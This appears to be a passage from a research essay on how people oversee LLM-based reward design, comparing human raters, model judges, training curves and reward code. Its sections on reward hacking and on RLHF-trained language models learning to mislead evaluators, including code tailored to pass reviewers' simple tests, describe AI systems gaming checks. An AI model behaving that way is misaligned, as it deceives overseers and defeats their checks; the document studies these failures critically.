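The reward for alternating legs uses entries 12 and 13, the positions of the first two joints. The published listing does not include the file that identifies these joints, which defines the robot's body, but the available evidence suggests they are in the waist. Ma and colleagues print the observations for a humanoid in another simulator, where three abdomen joints come before the first hip joint. The order is the same for a related robot with 21 joints in lamour-rl's *humanoid env*, a documentation page for a different software package.

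Exactly which joints entries 12 and 13 are remains unsettled, but they are very unlikely to be one from each leg. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, the simulator that Eureka used orders joints depth-first, following one branch of the body to its end before starting the next. Even if a leg came first, the list would go through that leg's hip, knee and ankle before reaching the other leg, so the two entries would be joints of the same leg.

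The formula would be a poor measure of alternation even with the right joints. Call the two positions $a$ and $b$, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The second reward adds $|a-b|$, the distance between them at a single moment. A robot that keeps one leg forward and the other back forever earns as much as this term can pay. The fourth reward then subtracts a penalty for "not using both legs equally", and together the two terms come to

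$$|a-b|-|a+b-1|$$

This is never above zero when the positions are equal. It reaches its maximum of 1 when one joint is at its upper limit and the other is at or below the middle of its range. A robot that swaps the two positions must pass through the point where they are equal, so it scores less on the way than one that holds a lopsided pose. GPT-4 added the penalty to stop the robot from hopping on one foot, but if the entries had been a left and a right leg joint, the two terms together would have rewarded a pose rather like that of a hopping robot.

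### Better running, wrong explanation

After the second reward, the person wrote that "the legs are indeed alternating". The "indeed" suggests that the person had read GPT-4's explanation and saw the video as confirming it. In the published listing, however, the term that GPT-4 said would reward alternating legs almost certainly compared two joints that could not show whether the legs alternated. The person's inference would still be natural, because the legs did alternate after GPT-4 announced the reward.

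Something else must then have produced the change, and there are several candidates in the transcript. The second reward also introduced the term for an upright torso, which reads the correct entry. The reward for speed favours an alternating gait anyway, if training happens to find one. A bonus for moving two waist joints apart might twist the body in a way that helps the legs swing. The change could also be due to chance, because Eureka normally trains only one policy on each intermediate reward. Training several policies on the second reward, with and without the leg term, would have helped narrow down the cause.

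The person in this dialogue was a good reviewer by most standards. They described each fault precisely and read the code closely enough to notice a missing penalty. But the misdirected foot penalty remained in four consecutive rewards, and the reviewer did not mention it in any of the three comments that followed its introduction. This error is much harder to spot than a deletion, because nothing in the reward function looks wrong until someone counts through the observations in a different piece of code.

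This run shows that a policy can improve after a comment even when the stated reason for the improvement is wrong. The low-torso penalty used the right quantity, so restoring it at the person's request changed what training rewarded. For the legs, the person got better behaviour and an explanation that seemed to fit it, but could not tell from the video that the explanation was wrong. One run cannot show how often this happens or whether a different reviewer would have caught more.

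## Studies in which people rank the results, or a model does it for them

The person in Eureka's published run had to describe every fault in words and rely on GPT-4 to turn the descriptions into code. Ranking is easier for people because they only have to watch rollouts and pick the ones they prefer. Their choices determine which reward functions are kept, even if nobody can say what was wrong with the others. It is also easy to have a model choose instead, and methods designed around human choices now often use none.

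### Turning choices into a score

One choice only puts two policies in order, so a loop has to combine many choices before it can select from a large batch. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, do this with Elo ratings. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy A meets policy B, their current ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ give A an expected result of

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}$$

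and A's rating then changes by $32(f-E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 if the evaluator prefers A, 0 if the evaluator prefers B and 0.5 for a tie. Between two policies at 1500, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A policy at 1600 gains only about 12 points for beating one at 1500, but loses about 20 if the evaluator prefers the weaker one.

The rating then becomes the fitness of the reward function used to train the policy. REvolve keeps its reward functions in 13 separate groups and adds a new one to a group only if its rating is at least the group's average. Higher-rated functions are also more likely to be chosen as parents of the next generation. GPT-4 creates each new function by either changing one component of a single parent or combining components from two.

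The method for the racing game Gran Turismo uses a related technique, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $s$ and sets the chance that policy $i$ beats policy $j$ at

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

A policy of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The model uses the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices together, whereas Elo adjusts the ratings after each choice.

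With in-context preference learning (ICPL, 2024), people pick the best and worst videos in a batch. Two picks from $n$ videos determine $2n-3$ of the pairwise comparisons, because the best one beats all the others and everything else beats the worst. With six videos, that is nine of the fifteen pairs. The language model can then build on the reward function behind the best video and steer away from the one behind the worst, but the picks don't show how the others rank.

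None of these schemes measures whether any policy is good enough. In Elo, the winner gains the points the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1500 whether all the policies drive well or all crash. A tie between two dangerous policies counts the same as a tie between two safe ones. One remedy is to include a rollout of known quality among the candidates, as Hazra and colleagues did in their final driving comparison, where evaluators also judged an expert human driver.

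### Ten evaluators per generation

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on three simulated tasks: driving a car through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. Each search ran for seven generations of 16 reward functions. In each generation, ten volunteers each judged 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, giving 200 judgements per generation and 1,400 over a full search. Each new policy could appear in up to 25 comparisons on average, though some comparisons included policies from earlier generations.

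The volunteers also ticked boxes to show what should be improved, and a template turned the ticked items into text for GPT-4. This makes the feedback quick to give and easy to combine, but a volunteer who notices a problem that has no box can only vote against the policy.

Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve without human feedback, a comparison that most of the builders' demonstrations lack. They replaced the votes with a hand-designed fitness function and the ticked boxes with reward statistics, keeping the number of generations and candidates the same. They did the same with Eureka. Evaluators who had not taken part in the searches then compared the best policies from each version.

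| Final Elo rating | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automated | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automated | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The version with people ranked above its automated counterpart in all six comparisons. The gaps between the two versions of REvolve are modest. If the ratings had settled, these gaps would mean that evaluators prefer the version with people 57% to 60% of the time. But Elo ratings that all start at 1500 need many comparisons to spread out, so the order of the ratings is more informative than the size of the gaps.

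More surprisingly, the versions that used human feedback also scored higher on the hand-designed fitness functions, which the automated versions had used to select their candidates. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automated feedback gave too little information on two of the tasks, where it consisted only of the humanoid's speed and the number of steps the hand needed. People could report more than that. This fits the idea that human input helps a search find better policies, even when the fitness functions are used to judge them.

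This is better evidence for human input than a single commented run, but training was expensive, so there were only two random seeds. People also gave their votes and ticked boxes together, so the results can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of the feedback. On the driving task, the choice of search method mattered at least as much as whether people were involved, since automated REvolve beat Eureka with people.

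The near-tie with the human driver is based on evaluators' judgments of short clips from the standard driving environment. Hazra and colleagues later trained new policies with the same reward function in a setting with more moving traffic, where the human driver lasted all 1,000 steps and the policies lasted 135 on average. They suspect that the car's visual system failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward function may not be to blame. But someone who saw only the ratings could easily have concluded that the car drove about as well as a person.

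### A volunteer who preferred the lower score

When people's choices and a fitness score disagree, someone has to decide which to believe. In one ICPL trial, a volunteer rated a policy that scored 4.520 above one that scored 5.937, but correctly identified the worst policy.

Judged by the score, this choice was a serious mistake, because the loop went on to build on a policy that scored about a quarter lower than the best available. "Mistake" is the right word if the volunteer was supposed to find the highest-scoring policy and couldn't see the difference. Small differences in speed or distance are hard to judge by eye. The volunteer's correct choice of the worst policy fits this explanation, because extremes are easier to spot than a narrow lead.

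It fits the other explanation just as well. An attentive volunteer who can recognise a bad policy may also have a reason for rejecting the top scorer, such as an ugly or unstable movement that the score ignores. The students who compared Eureka's two runners preferred the slower one, and Ma and colleagues counted that as a success for human feedback. It would be inconsistent to call that preference insight and a similar choice in this study an error only because the two groups of researchers hoped for different results.

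The two scores alone can't show why the volunteer chose one video over the other, but a short follow-up could. The volunteer could see the same two videos again in the opposite order, without being reminded of the first choice. If the choice flips, it was probably close to a guess. If it stays the same, the researchers could reveal the scores and ask whether the volunteer wants to change the answer. A volunteer who says "I didn't realise it was faster" made an error, while one who says "I know, but it keeps stumbling" has a preference that the score leaves out.

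Without such a follow-up, treating the choice as a legitimate preference seems the better default, because people are in the loop to catch what the score may miss about what they want. If a choice were good only when it agreed with the score, the search could use the score alone and nobody would need to be asked. The drawback is that some of these choices will be plain errors, and the search will build on them. But the volunteer's choice did at least count, which is one of the two things that being in charge requires.

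### Models choose and a person comments

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with no fitness function during the search. According to the summary in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model writes reward components, and a filter selects only the candidates most consistent with earlier preferences to use in training. Models then compare the trained agents in pairs, a Bradley–Terry ranking picks the winner, and a person comments on it.

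This saves a lot of viewing, because the person reviews only one policy per round. They can still put any concern into words, and their comments have the same strengths and weaknesses as those in Eureka and Text2Reward. But they no longer select the policy. If a cautious driving policy loses to an aggressive one in the comparisons, the person never learns that the cautious one existed, and can only ask for something like it in the next round.

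Earlier choices also affect which candidates get trained. If the models wrongly choose cars that cut across the edge of the track, the filter will tend to pass rewards that encourage this, and the person may repeatedly see winners that cut corners. The language model that chooses between agents also works from another model's written descriptions of the clips, so a fault can affect the choice only if the description includes it. A comment from the person might eventually correct the problem, but only if they recognise corner-cutting as a fault and not just as how the car drives.

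### A model judge and a package

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system with no person in the loop. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions for them. After training, GPT-5 acts as a vision-language model judge. It looks at images from three rollouts of each policy and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written reason. RDA selects the policy with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the reasons to revise both the subtasks and the reward code.

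The package task shows why Lee and colleagues wanted a judge that looks at behaviour. A simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal. They compared RDA with the benchmark's own rewards and with a version of Eureka that had the same language model, instructions and training budget. To measure "alignment", they had a different model, GPT-4.1, rate from videos how well the finished policies followed the instruction.

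| Source of the reward, package task | Success rate | Alignment rating |
|---|---|---|
| RDA | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Eureka | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Human-written, detailed | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Human-written, success test only | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the goal. The success test only checks where the package ends up, so a search guided by that test would not penalize throwing. The same weakness made a robot's painful scratching look like good care. RDA's judge could penalize throwing, and RDA's policy pushed the package as asked. With the detailed human-written reward, the humanoid reached the box but never completed a delivery. A caption in the paper describes this reward as successful, which contradicts both the introduction and the detailed results.

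To find out what made the difference, Lee and colleagues added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over the package task and a task in which a robot plugs in a charger. Eureka alone had an alignment rating of 0.31. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised it only to 0.35, but adding the judge's analysis of rollouts raised it to 0.82. So most of the gain came from examining the robot's behaviour, which is also the main thing a human reviewer would add.

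### Whose idea were the hands?

The published revision for the package task shows how much a model judge can decide. In an early round, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave this half marks for hand contact, tightened the subtask to require both hands, and rewrote the reward so that moving the box earned almost nothing unless both hands were in place. Lee and colleagues describe the leaning as a violation of the instruction.

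But the instruction they quote for this run doesn't mention hands. It requires the humanoid to maintain contact, which a torso against a box satisfies. GPT-5 added the requirement to use hands when it split the instruction into subtasks, and then judged the policy against it. Another example in the paper does specify pushing with both hands, so the researchers may well have wanted this, but a warehouse operator who cared only about undamaged packages might not. In Text2Reward, a person had to decide which way up an ant should lie, whereas here a model settled a similar question and the procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the answer.

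The judge also depends on the reward function it is supposed to judge. Its prompt contains the images, the reward code and the value of each reward component, and it has to support every score with evidence from both the images and the reward information. This helped in one rollout where the box seemed to come to rest at the target. The reward for finishing had stayed at zero throughout, so GPT-5 could tell that the box had not come within the required 0.1 metres. The images alone might not have shown that, especially as each query contained only 20 of them for rollouts of up to 500 steps.

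If the reward code is wrong, however, the judge receives wrong evidence with a label that makes it look right. In Eureka's humanoid run, the term labelled as a penalty for having both feet off the ground was calculated from two joint forces. A judge that saw a value near zero for that term could have taken it as evidence that the robot kept its feet on the ground. A person who watched only the video would have avoided that particular mistake.

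As a precaution against bias, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 for the final ratings. Each task received 60 ratings (three seeds, five videos per seed and four ratings per video), none of them from a person. On a basketball task, RDA's policies got a perfect alignment rating of 1.00 but a success rate of 0.00. Lee and colleagues report elsewhere that rewards for catching the ball kept the humanoid from learning to throw it at the basket. A perfect rating was supposed to mean that the agent achieved every goal as intended, so this one looks plainly wrong.

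Over the four humanoid tasks, RDA's average alignment rating was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47. Without basketball, the averages are 0.60 and about 0.46, so RDA's lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. According to the paper, the 1-to-5 ratings were divided by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible result, but several results are lower. The ratings were probably converted in a different way, which wouldn't change the order of the methods.

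The package and basketball tasks show the value of using both a success test and a model judge, since the two could fail in different ways. On the package task, a thrown package passed the success test, but the model judge caught it. On basketball, the model judge approved a policy that never scored, which the success test caught.

### How many people are left

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a methods table with twelve entries, and only one, the interactive variant of Text2Reward, has a human evaluator. That person writes comments but doesn't rank or choose between policies. Eight of the other entries rank their candidates by the benchmark's score.

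The table somewhat understates the role of people in the original papers, because the benchmark uses automated variants of REvolve and the Gran Turismo method. If the table included the versions with people instead, three of the twelve methods would have a human evaluator.

The substitution affects what later readers will understand "REvolve" to mean. REvolve was the strongest overall of the six published methods compared in the benchmark, and fell behind only RDA on one group of humanoid tasks. No volunteers took part in any of those searches. The result supports REvolve's way of maintaining many candidates, but it isn't evidence about the value of human choices. A team that adopts REvolve because of that ranking could easily adopt the automated version and leave out the part that gave people a say.

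*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct record, because it lists where people intervened. Its system generates reward machines, a different form of reward function that divides a task into stages, such as "find the key" and "open the door", and rewards the agent when an event moves it from one stage to the next. One model writes the machine and a second criticises it over several rounds. A person can take the critic's place in any round.

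People intervened in three of the seven entries, which cover individual tasks or groups of tasks:

- In a task about unlocking a door, the machine had no provision for an agent that drops the key after picking it up. A person pointed this out and the model added the missing step.
- In a task with a key hidden in one of several rooms, the machine paid out too rarely for the agent to learn. A person suggested rewards for progress such as entering a new room.
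- In a set of robot-arm tasks, the agent learned to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A person changed the sizes of the rewards but kept the events that triggered them.

A sensible correction can create a new problem, as the dropped key shows. The agent gets a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key. If dropping it sent the agent back to the first stage without a penalty, the agent could get another 0.1 each time it dropped the key and picked it up again. The final machine subtracts 0.1 for dropping the key, so the loop's total reward is zero. Creus Castanver and colleagues give the general condition that no cycle of stages may have a positive total reward. A simple program could check this for any machine without using a person or a model judge, but it couldn't check whether the stages describe the right task.

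All three interventions dealt with machines that had gaps or made learning difficult. None involved a person objecting to a policy that had done well by the system's own measure. They show people helping to debug, but offer little evidence about whether people would have stopped a successful policy with an unacceptable side effect.

The largest entry, a set of 1,000 reward machines for small grid-world puzzles, had no human intervention. A language model that had not written any of the machines judged whether they were correct. Creus Castanver and colleagues used ten of these puzzles in their main test of training on several tasks at once, so for most of the machines the model's judgment was the main evidence of quality. The entry for the simplest door-and-key tasks is also listed as having no intervention, but a person checked the final machine, so "no intervention" can mean either that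 a person approved the result or that nobody checked it.

### What a model judge saves

The strongest practical reason to replace people is the number of searches. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran 180 searches to test one method on all its tasks. At REvolve's rate of 200 human judgements per generation, running each search for five generations would take 180,000 judgements. Few research groups could organise this, but without many repeated searches it is hard to tell whether a method is better or just lucky.

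For a single search, the case for replacing people with a model is weaker than it first appears. One generation of REvolve's driving task took about 50 hours to train on 16 high-end graphics processors. Watching 200 pairs of clips one after another takes roughly three and a half to four and a half hours in total, or less than half an hour for each of the ten volunteers. Training is the expensive part. The main inconvenience is that all ten people have to be available whenever a generation finishes, possibly at night, and the search has to wait until they have voted.

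A model judge also applies written criteria more consistently than people do, from the first rollout to the thousandth. But its answers still vary, which is why Lee and colleagues asked for four ratings of every video. Consistency also helps only if the criteria and the evidence are right, since a judge could mistake a catch for a basket every time.

Several people can partly correct each other's errors. If nine evaluators each choose the better policy 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Nine answers from one model help less if they all share a blind spot. Of the 30 design choices the benchmark tested, four clearly helped, and repeated judging by a vision-language model was not one of them. People can share blind spots too, especially when they all watch the same video, so ten volunteers are less reliable than ten independent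 checks.

### Who checks the judge?

When the benchmark ran RDA, Claude Opus 5 both wrote the reward functions and judged the rollouts, as GPT-5 did in the original. If one model does both and misinterprets the task, it may write a reward for the wrong behaviour and then approve the result for the same reason. Choosing the highest-rated of many candidates can make this worse, because it favours whatever the judge overrates.

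A model judge can still guide a search reasonably well. The benchmark includes two new methods that differ only in how they rank candidates. The one that uses the benchmark's own reward ranked first overall, and the one that uses a model judge ranked second, despite having no access to the benchmark's score. So for simple tasks where success is easy to see, the loss from using a judge may be small.

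A benchmark can reveal a bad judge only because it has a separate measure of success. The open-ended tasks where a judge would be most useful may have no such measure, and without one the basketball policy would have been recorded as perfect. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and GPT-4.1 did not catch the mistake about the basketball policy.

The benchmark's own judge had a similar problem. The model kept scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered. People discovered this when they looked at the clips, and the team rendered them again from a better angle. The people only had to notice that the videos didn't show the outcome, which didn't require being better than the model at comparing policies.

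## What people can judge from videos, training curves and reward code

Judging the behaviour in a clip is harder than noticing a bad camera angle. In a small study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, how well people judged behaviour depended heavily on the task.

### Two raters and 257 clips

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips from 22 simulated tasks. Each clip showed one rollout of a policy produced by a reward design loop, along with the task description. The raters scored completion (whether the robot did the task) on a five-point scale and, for most clips, also scored naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). They also recorded how confident they were in each score. The clips came in random order, and nothing showed which method had produced them. Clips played in a loop, and raters could pause but not rewind them.

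The researchers then compared the completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same filmed episode. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings of the clips match and around 0 if they are unrelated. The averages below run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm opens a drawer | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
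| Gym MuJoCo | A simple body hops or swims | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot arm helps a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The Meta-World result isn't surprising, since anyone can see whether a drawer is open. The low figures at the bottom are uncertain because the Assistax clips come from five tasks and HumanoidBench contributed only two. The 95% interval for the Assistax correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The raters also knew these tasks far better than most people would, so an outsider might well do worse.

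The two raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.83 on completion (24 shared clips) and 0.54 on naturalness (17 shared clips). Even on completion they gave exactly the same score only 42% of the time, so they mostly agreed on which clips were better but used the scale differently. This hardly matters when a loop only ranks candidates, but it matters a good deal if a policy needs a certain rating before anyone may use it. Some of the disagreement about naturalness came from individual raters being inconsistent. When a rater saw a clip again without warning, the naturalness score matched the earlier one 62% of the time, compared with 84% for completion.

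### Force leaves no trace on video

Human ratings correlated only weakly with benchmark scores on both Assistax and HumanoidBench. On average, raters scored Assistax's patient-care robots higher than the benchmark did, which reflects the limits of judging from video. They rated the humanoids in HumanoidBench lower than the benchmark did, mostly because the benchmark's scoring is flawed.

On Assistax, the score is the share of time during which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition. Raters often couldn't tell from the camera distance whether the tool was touching the patient. They saw an arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose. They could flag a clip as impossible to judge, but did so for only 13 ratings across the whole study. Raters seem to have filled in what they couldn't see with what looked likely. The model judge had done something similar with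 the badly angled clips.

A closer camera would have helped reviewers see contact, but not necessarily force. The itch-scratching robot applied 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A simulated patient doesn't flinch or bruise unless programmed to, so a careful reviewer could watch the clip repeatedly and still approve it. The relevant information was available in the simulator, because Assistax includes a separate reward meant to capture human preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it.

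The paper proposes giving model judges the measurements that the task depends on, such as velocity when the task is about speed. Human reviewers need these measurements just as much.

### Hopping backwards for a good score

HumanoidBench had the opposite problem, in that unnatural movement could earn a high reward. The benchmark's reference reward combines posture, forward speed and low effort. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of it, but the humanoids flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check whether training had just happened to find strange policies, the researchers scripted two by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

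The raters gave the lowest possible score in 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings of humanoids, and they reported high confidence in all 73. They reported high confidence in 60% of naturalness ratings for Meta-World and 47% for Assistax. The difference makes sense, because most people know what walking looks like, but few have a settled view on how a robot arm should open a window.

The correlation of 0.26 is therefore weak evidence about people's ability to judge a gait. The paper suggests that success in this domain is hard to see, for instance because forward speed is difficult to estimate when the gait is poor, and that may explain part of the low correlation. But the raters also placed nearly every clip near the bottom of the scale, which left little ranking to compare with the score. They did so because the humanoid was rewarded for movement that they didn't regard as walking. If the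 purpose is to get a humanoid to walk, the low correlation reflects an error in the score rather than in the ratings.

Completion ratings alone would also have failed to reveal some of these cases. Of the study's 75 clips with a high completion rating, 11 had a low naturalness rating. Reviewers who could rate only whether the robot did the task would have had no place to record the problem with about one in seven of the apparent successes.

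The same study compared the raters with its model judge, Claude Opus 5. People's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. The model's average gap was about the same on low-scoring policies but rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring ones, where a loop has to choose a winner. A gap is not always a rating error, because the humanoid scores were themselves unreliable.

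### A hand in front of the camera

People can recognise movements they can't define, and an early system relied on this to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the system taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip themselves, but the backflip it produced was less elegant.

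The system also produced a well-known failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The camera angle in the benchmark's clips hid outcomes by accident, but here training had pushed the policy towards the camera's blind spot. Appearing to grasp earned the same approval as grasping and was presumably easier to learn. This can happen without the robot having any notion of an audience. When training rewards people's approval, a reviewer should expect more misleading clips than chance alone would produce.

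*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a language model on a reward that imitates people's approval. Wen and colleagues used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked people to judge output from before and after training, without saying which was which. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

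Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one version of the question task, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% afterwards, so $r_B$, the share of bad results that reviewers reject, fell from 59% to about 35%. The evaluators were choosing between two possible answers, and after the model's training they chose wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. For programs, approval of wrong output rose by 18.3 points.

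The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, evaluators ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. After training, the model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators came up with, and the code was harder to read. The training had in effect adapted the programs to the checks people usually make. The same could happen to a reviewer who always watches a robot from the same angle and starting position.

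This may not carry over to reward design, because the models were small and training optimised an imitation of human approval directly. A few comments between rounds put far less pressure on a policy. REvolve is a closer match because it selects on hundreds of human votes per generation. Its better scores on the hand-designed fitness functions suggest that the votes selected for more than appearance.

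In the video study, ratings that people made with high confidence were closest to the benchmark score, with an average gap of 0.19. The gap was 0.27 for low confidence and 0.32 for medium confidence, though all three figures are very uncertain. The paper tentatively suggests putting extra effort into every rating below high confidence. That rule may be less reliable where training has rewarded approval. Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators became more likely to endorse wrong output with confidence in that situation, and extra checks on less confident ratings would miss those mistakes.

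### What a training curve adds

A training curve plots a number, such as reward or success rate, over the course of training. It takes seconds to read and summarises thousands of attempts, whereas a video shows one. Curves are most useful to a reviewer when compared, because reward can rise while success rate does not.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* turns such disagreements into automatic warnings. In its main tasks, an agent in a small grid world must do things like find a key, open a door and reach a goal. After a short trial run, a program gives a warning if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of attempts. The agent may then be collecting rewards for intermediate steps without finishing the task, which the paper calls reward flooding. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the intermediate rewards may be too weak to guide the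 agent.

These warnings depend on a trustworthy measure of success. In running tasks, which have no clear point of success or failure, the method produced false alarms. Using the trend in reward instead removed one cause of the false alarms but didn't reliably improve running. If the success measure is wrong, the method may give no warning. A humanoid that throws its package to the goal has an excellent success curve. So would one that hops backwards, if the curve showed HumanoidBench's reference reward.

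A single training curve is also better evidence about the reward function in some tasks than in others. On one of the key-and-door tasks, the standard deviation in success was 47.5 percentage points between different reward functions but only 0.3 points between training runs on the same function, so one curve is good evidence there. In the tasks with continuous movement, randomness in training seemed to matter more, so one good curve could be luck.

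Curves also rarely show what went wrong. The language model repaired rewards much less successfully with only the training numbers than with the full feedback. Adding a fixed description of common failures, with no diagnosis of the particular run, made up much of the difference. A checklist of common failures might also help human reviewers interpret curves, although the experiment didn't include any. Accurate labels matter too, as the mislabelled foot penalty in Eureka's humanoid run showed.

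### Experts and four numbers

Reward code covers situations that the videos don't show, so people could in principle learn things from it that they can't learn from videos and training curves. But it is hard to predict what behavior the code will lead to.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

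Even so, 53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. One of them reasoned as follows:

- Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1.
- Being both is worst, so it gets −1.
- Avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, so being only hungry gets 0.3 and being only thirsty gets −0.35.

Training maximises the sum of rewards over time, so numbers that each look sensible can together favour a bad policy. An agent that stays by the water earns 0.3 per step while it is hungry and not thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, the agent's chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty is only $0.9^9\approx0.39$, and once it is both hungry and thirsty it loses 1 per step until it gets back to the water. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Most of the experts (83%) considered how good each state was by itself,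 but only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

The experts could train agents and look at the results, but they could still miss a reward's failures because the food and water moved each time they trained a new agent. When the two were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but when they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. An expert who happened to see only the easy layouts had no warning that a reward might fail in the others. A reviewer of rollout videos has the same problem, because they see only the situations that somebody chose to film.

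Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to overfit, tuning their reward to one particular training setup. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 overfit. Each of them had earlier written a reward that did clearly better than their final one under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One expert gave up a reward that scored about 138,000 under a standard algorithm for one that scored about 1,000.

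In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by their results. They then changed the discount on later rewards from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reviewer who has only the reward code is therefore missing part of what determines the behaviour. Published work often omits such settings. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount, time step and conditions for ending an attempt. A reward design loop might overfit to its training setup, since it usually tests all its candidates with only one.

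### Reviewing somebody else's reward

A reviewer might catch what the writer of a reward function overlooked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested something close to this in the same grid world. Eleven practitioners chose between two reward functions, mostly ones that Booth's experts had written, and could consult videos of 12 rollouts ranked from best to worst. They picked the better function 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Six of them took longer and chose less well when they had only the reward functions.

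With an alignment score, the success rate rose to 93%. The score compares how a reward function and a person order the same pairs of rollouts. Without ties, it is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders. The paper's example is a self-driving car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values look reasonable. But a policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$ on average, so the reward favours it over staying parked. Most people would prefer the parked car. With four options to compare, the reward agrees with such a person on five pairs and disagrees on one, which gives a score of about 0.67.

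Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tried the alignment score on a harder problem. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander without training any policies. All could see the reward their weights gave each rollout in 15 pairs, and which rollout in each pair an expert preferred. Six could also see the alignment score. Policies trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

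The score mostly summarised information that everyone had, so the difference suggests that people struggle to combine many small comparisons in their heads. But the samples are tiny. The five participants without the score had an average success rate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. If that error is across participants, one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

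People had written or tuned the rewards in both studies. Model-written code is often longer and can come with a plausible explanation that doesn't match it, so these results may well overstate how reliably reviewers would find its faults. Reviewers also can't rely on comparing the code with the benchmark's reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no correlation between a generated reward's similarity to the reference reward and how well its policy performed (−0.08 and 0.08 on two groups of tasks).

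An alignment score is also limited by what the clips show. If someone ranks videos of robots scratching an itch but has no force readings, a reward that permits painful pressure can match that ranking perfectly. Combining sources helps only if one of them covers what the others leave out.

| Source of information | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Video of rollouts | Unnatural gaits, wrong postures, unfinished tasks | Force, exact speed, anything out of view, situations that nobody filmed |
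| Training curves | Stalled learning, high reward with little success | Faults in the success measure, behaviour that nobody measured, the cause of a failure |
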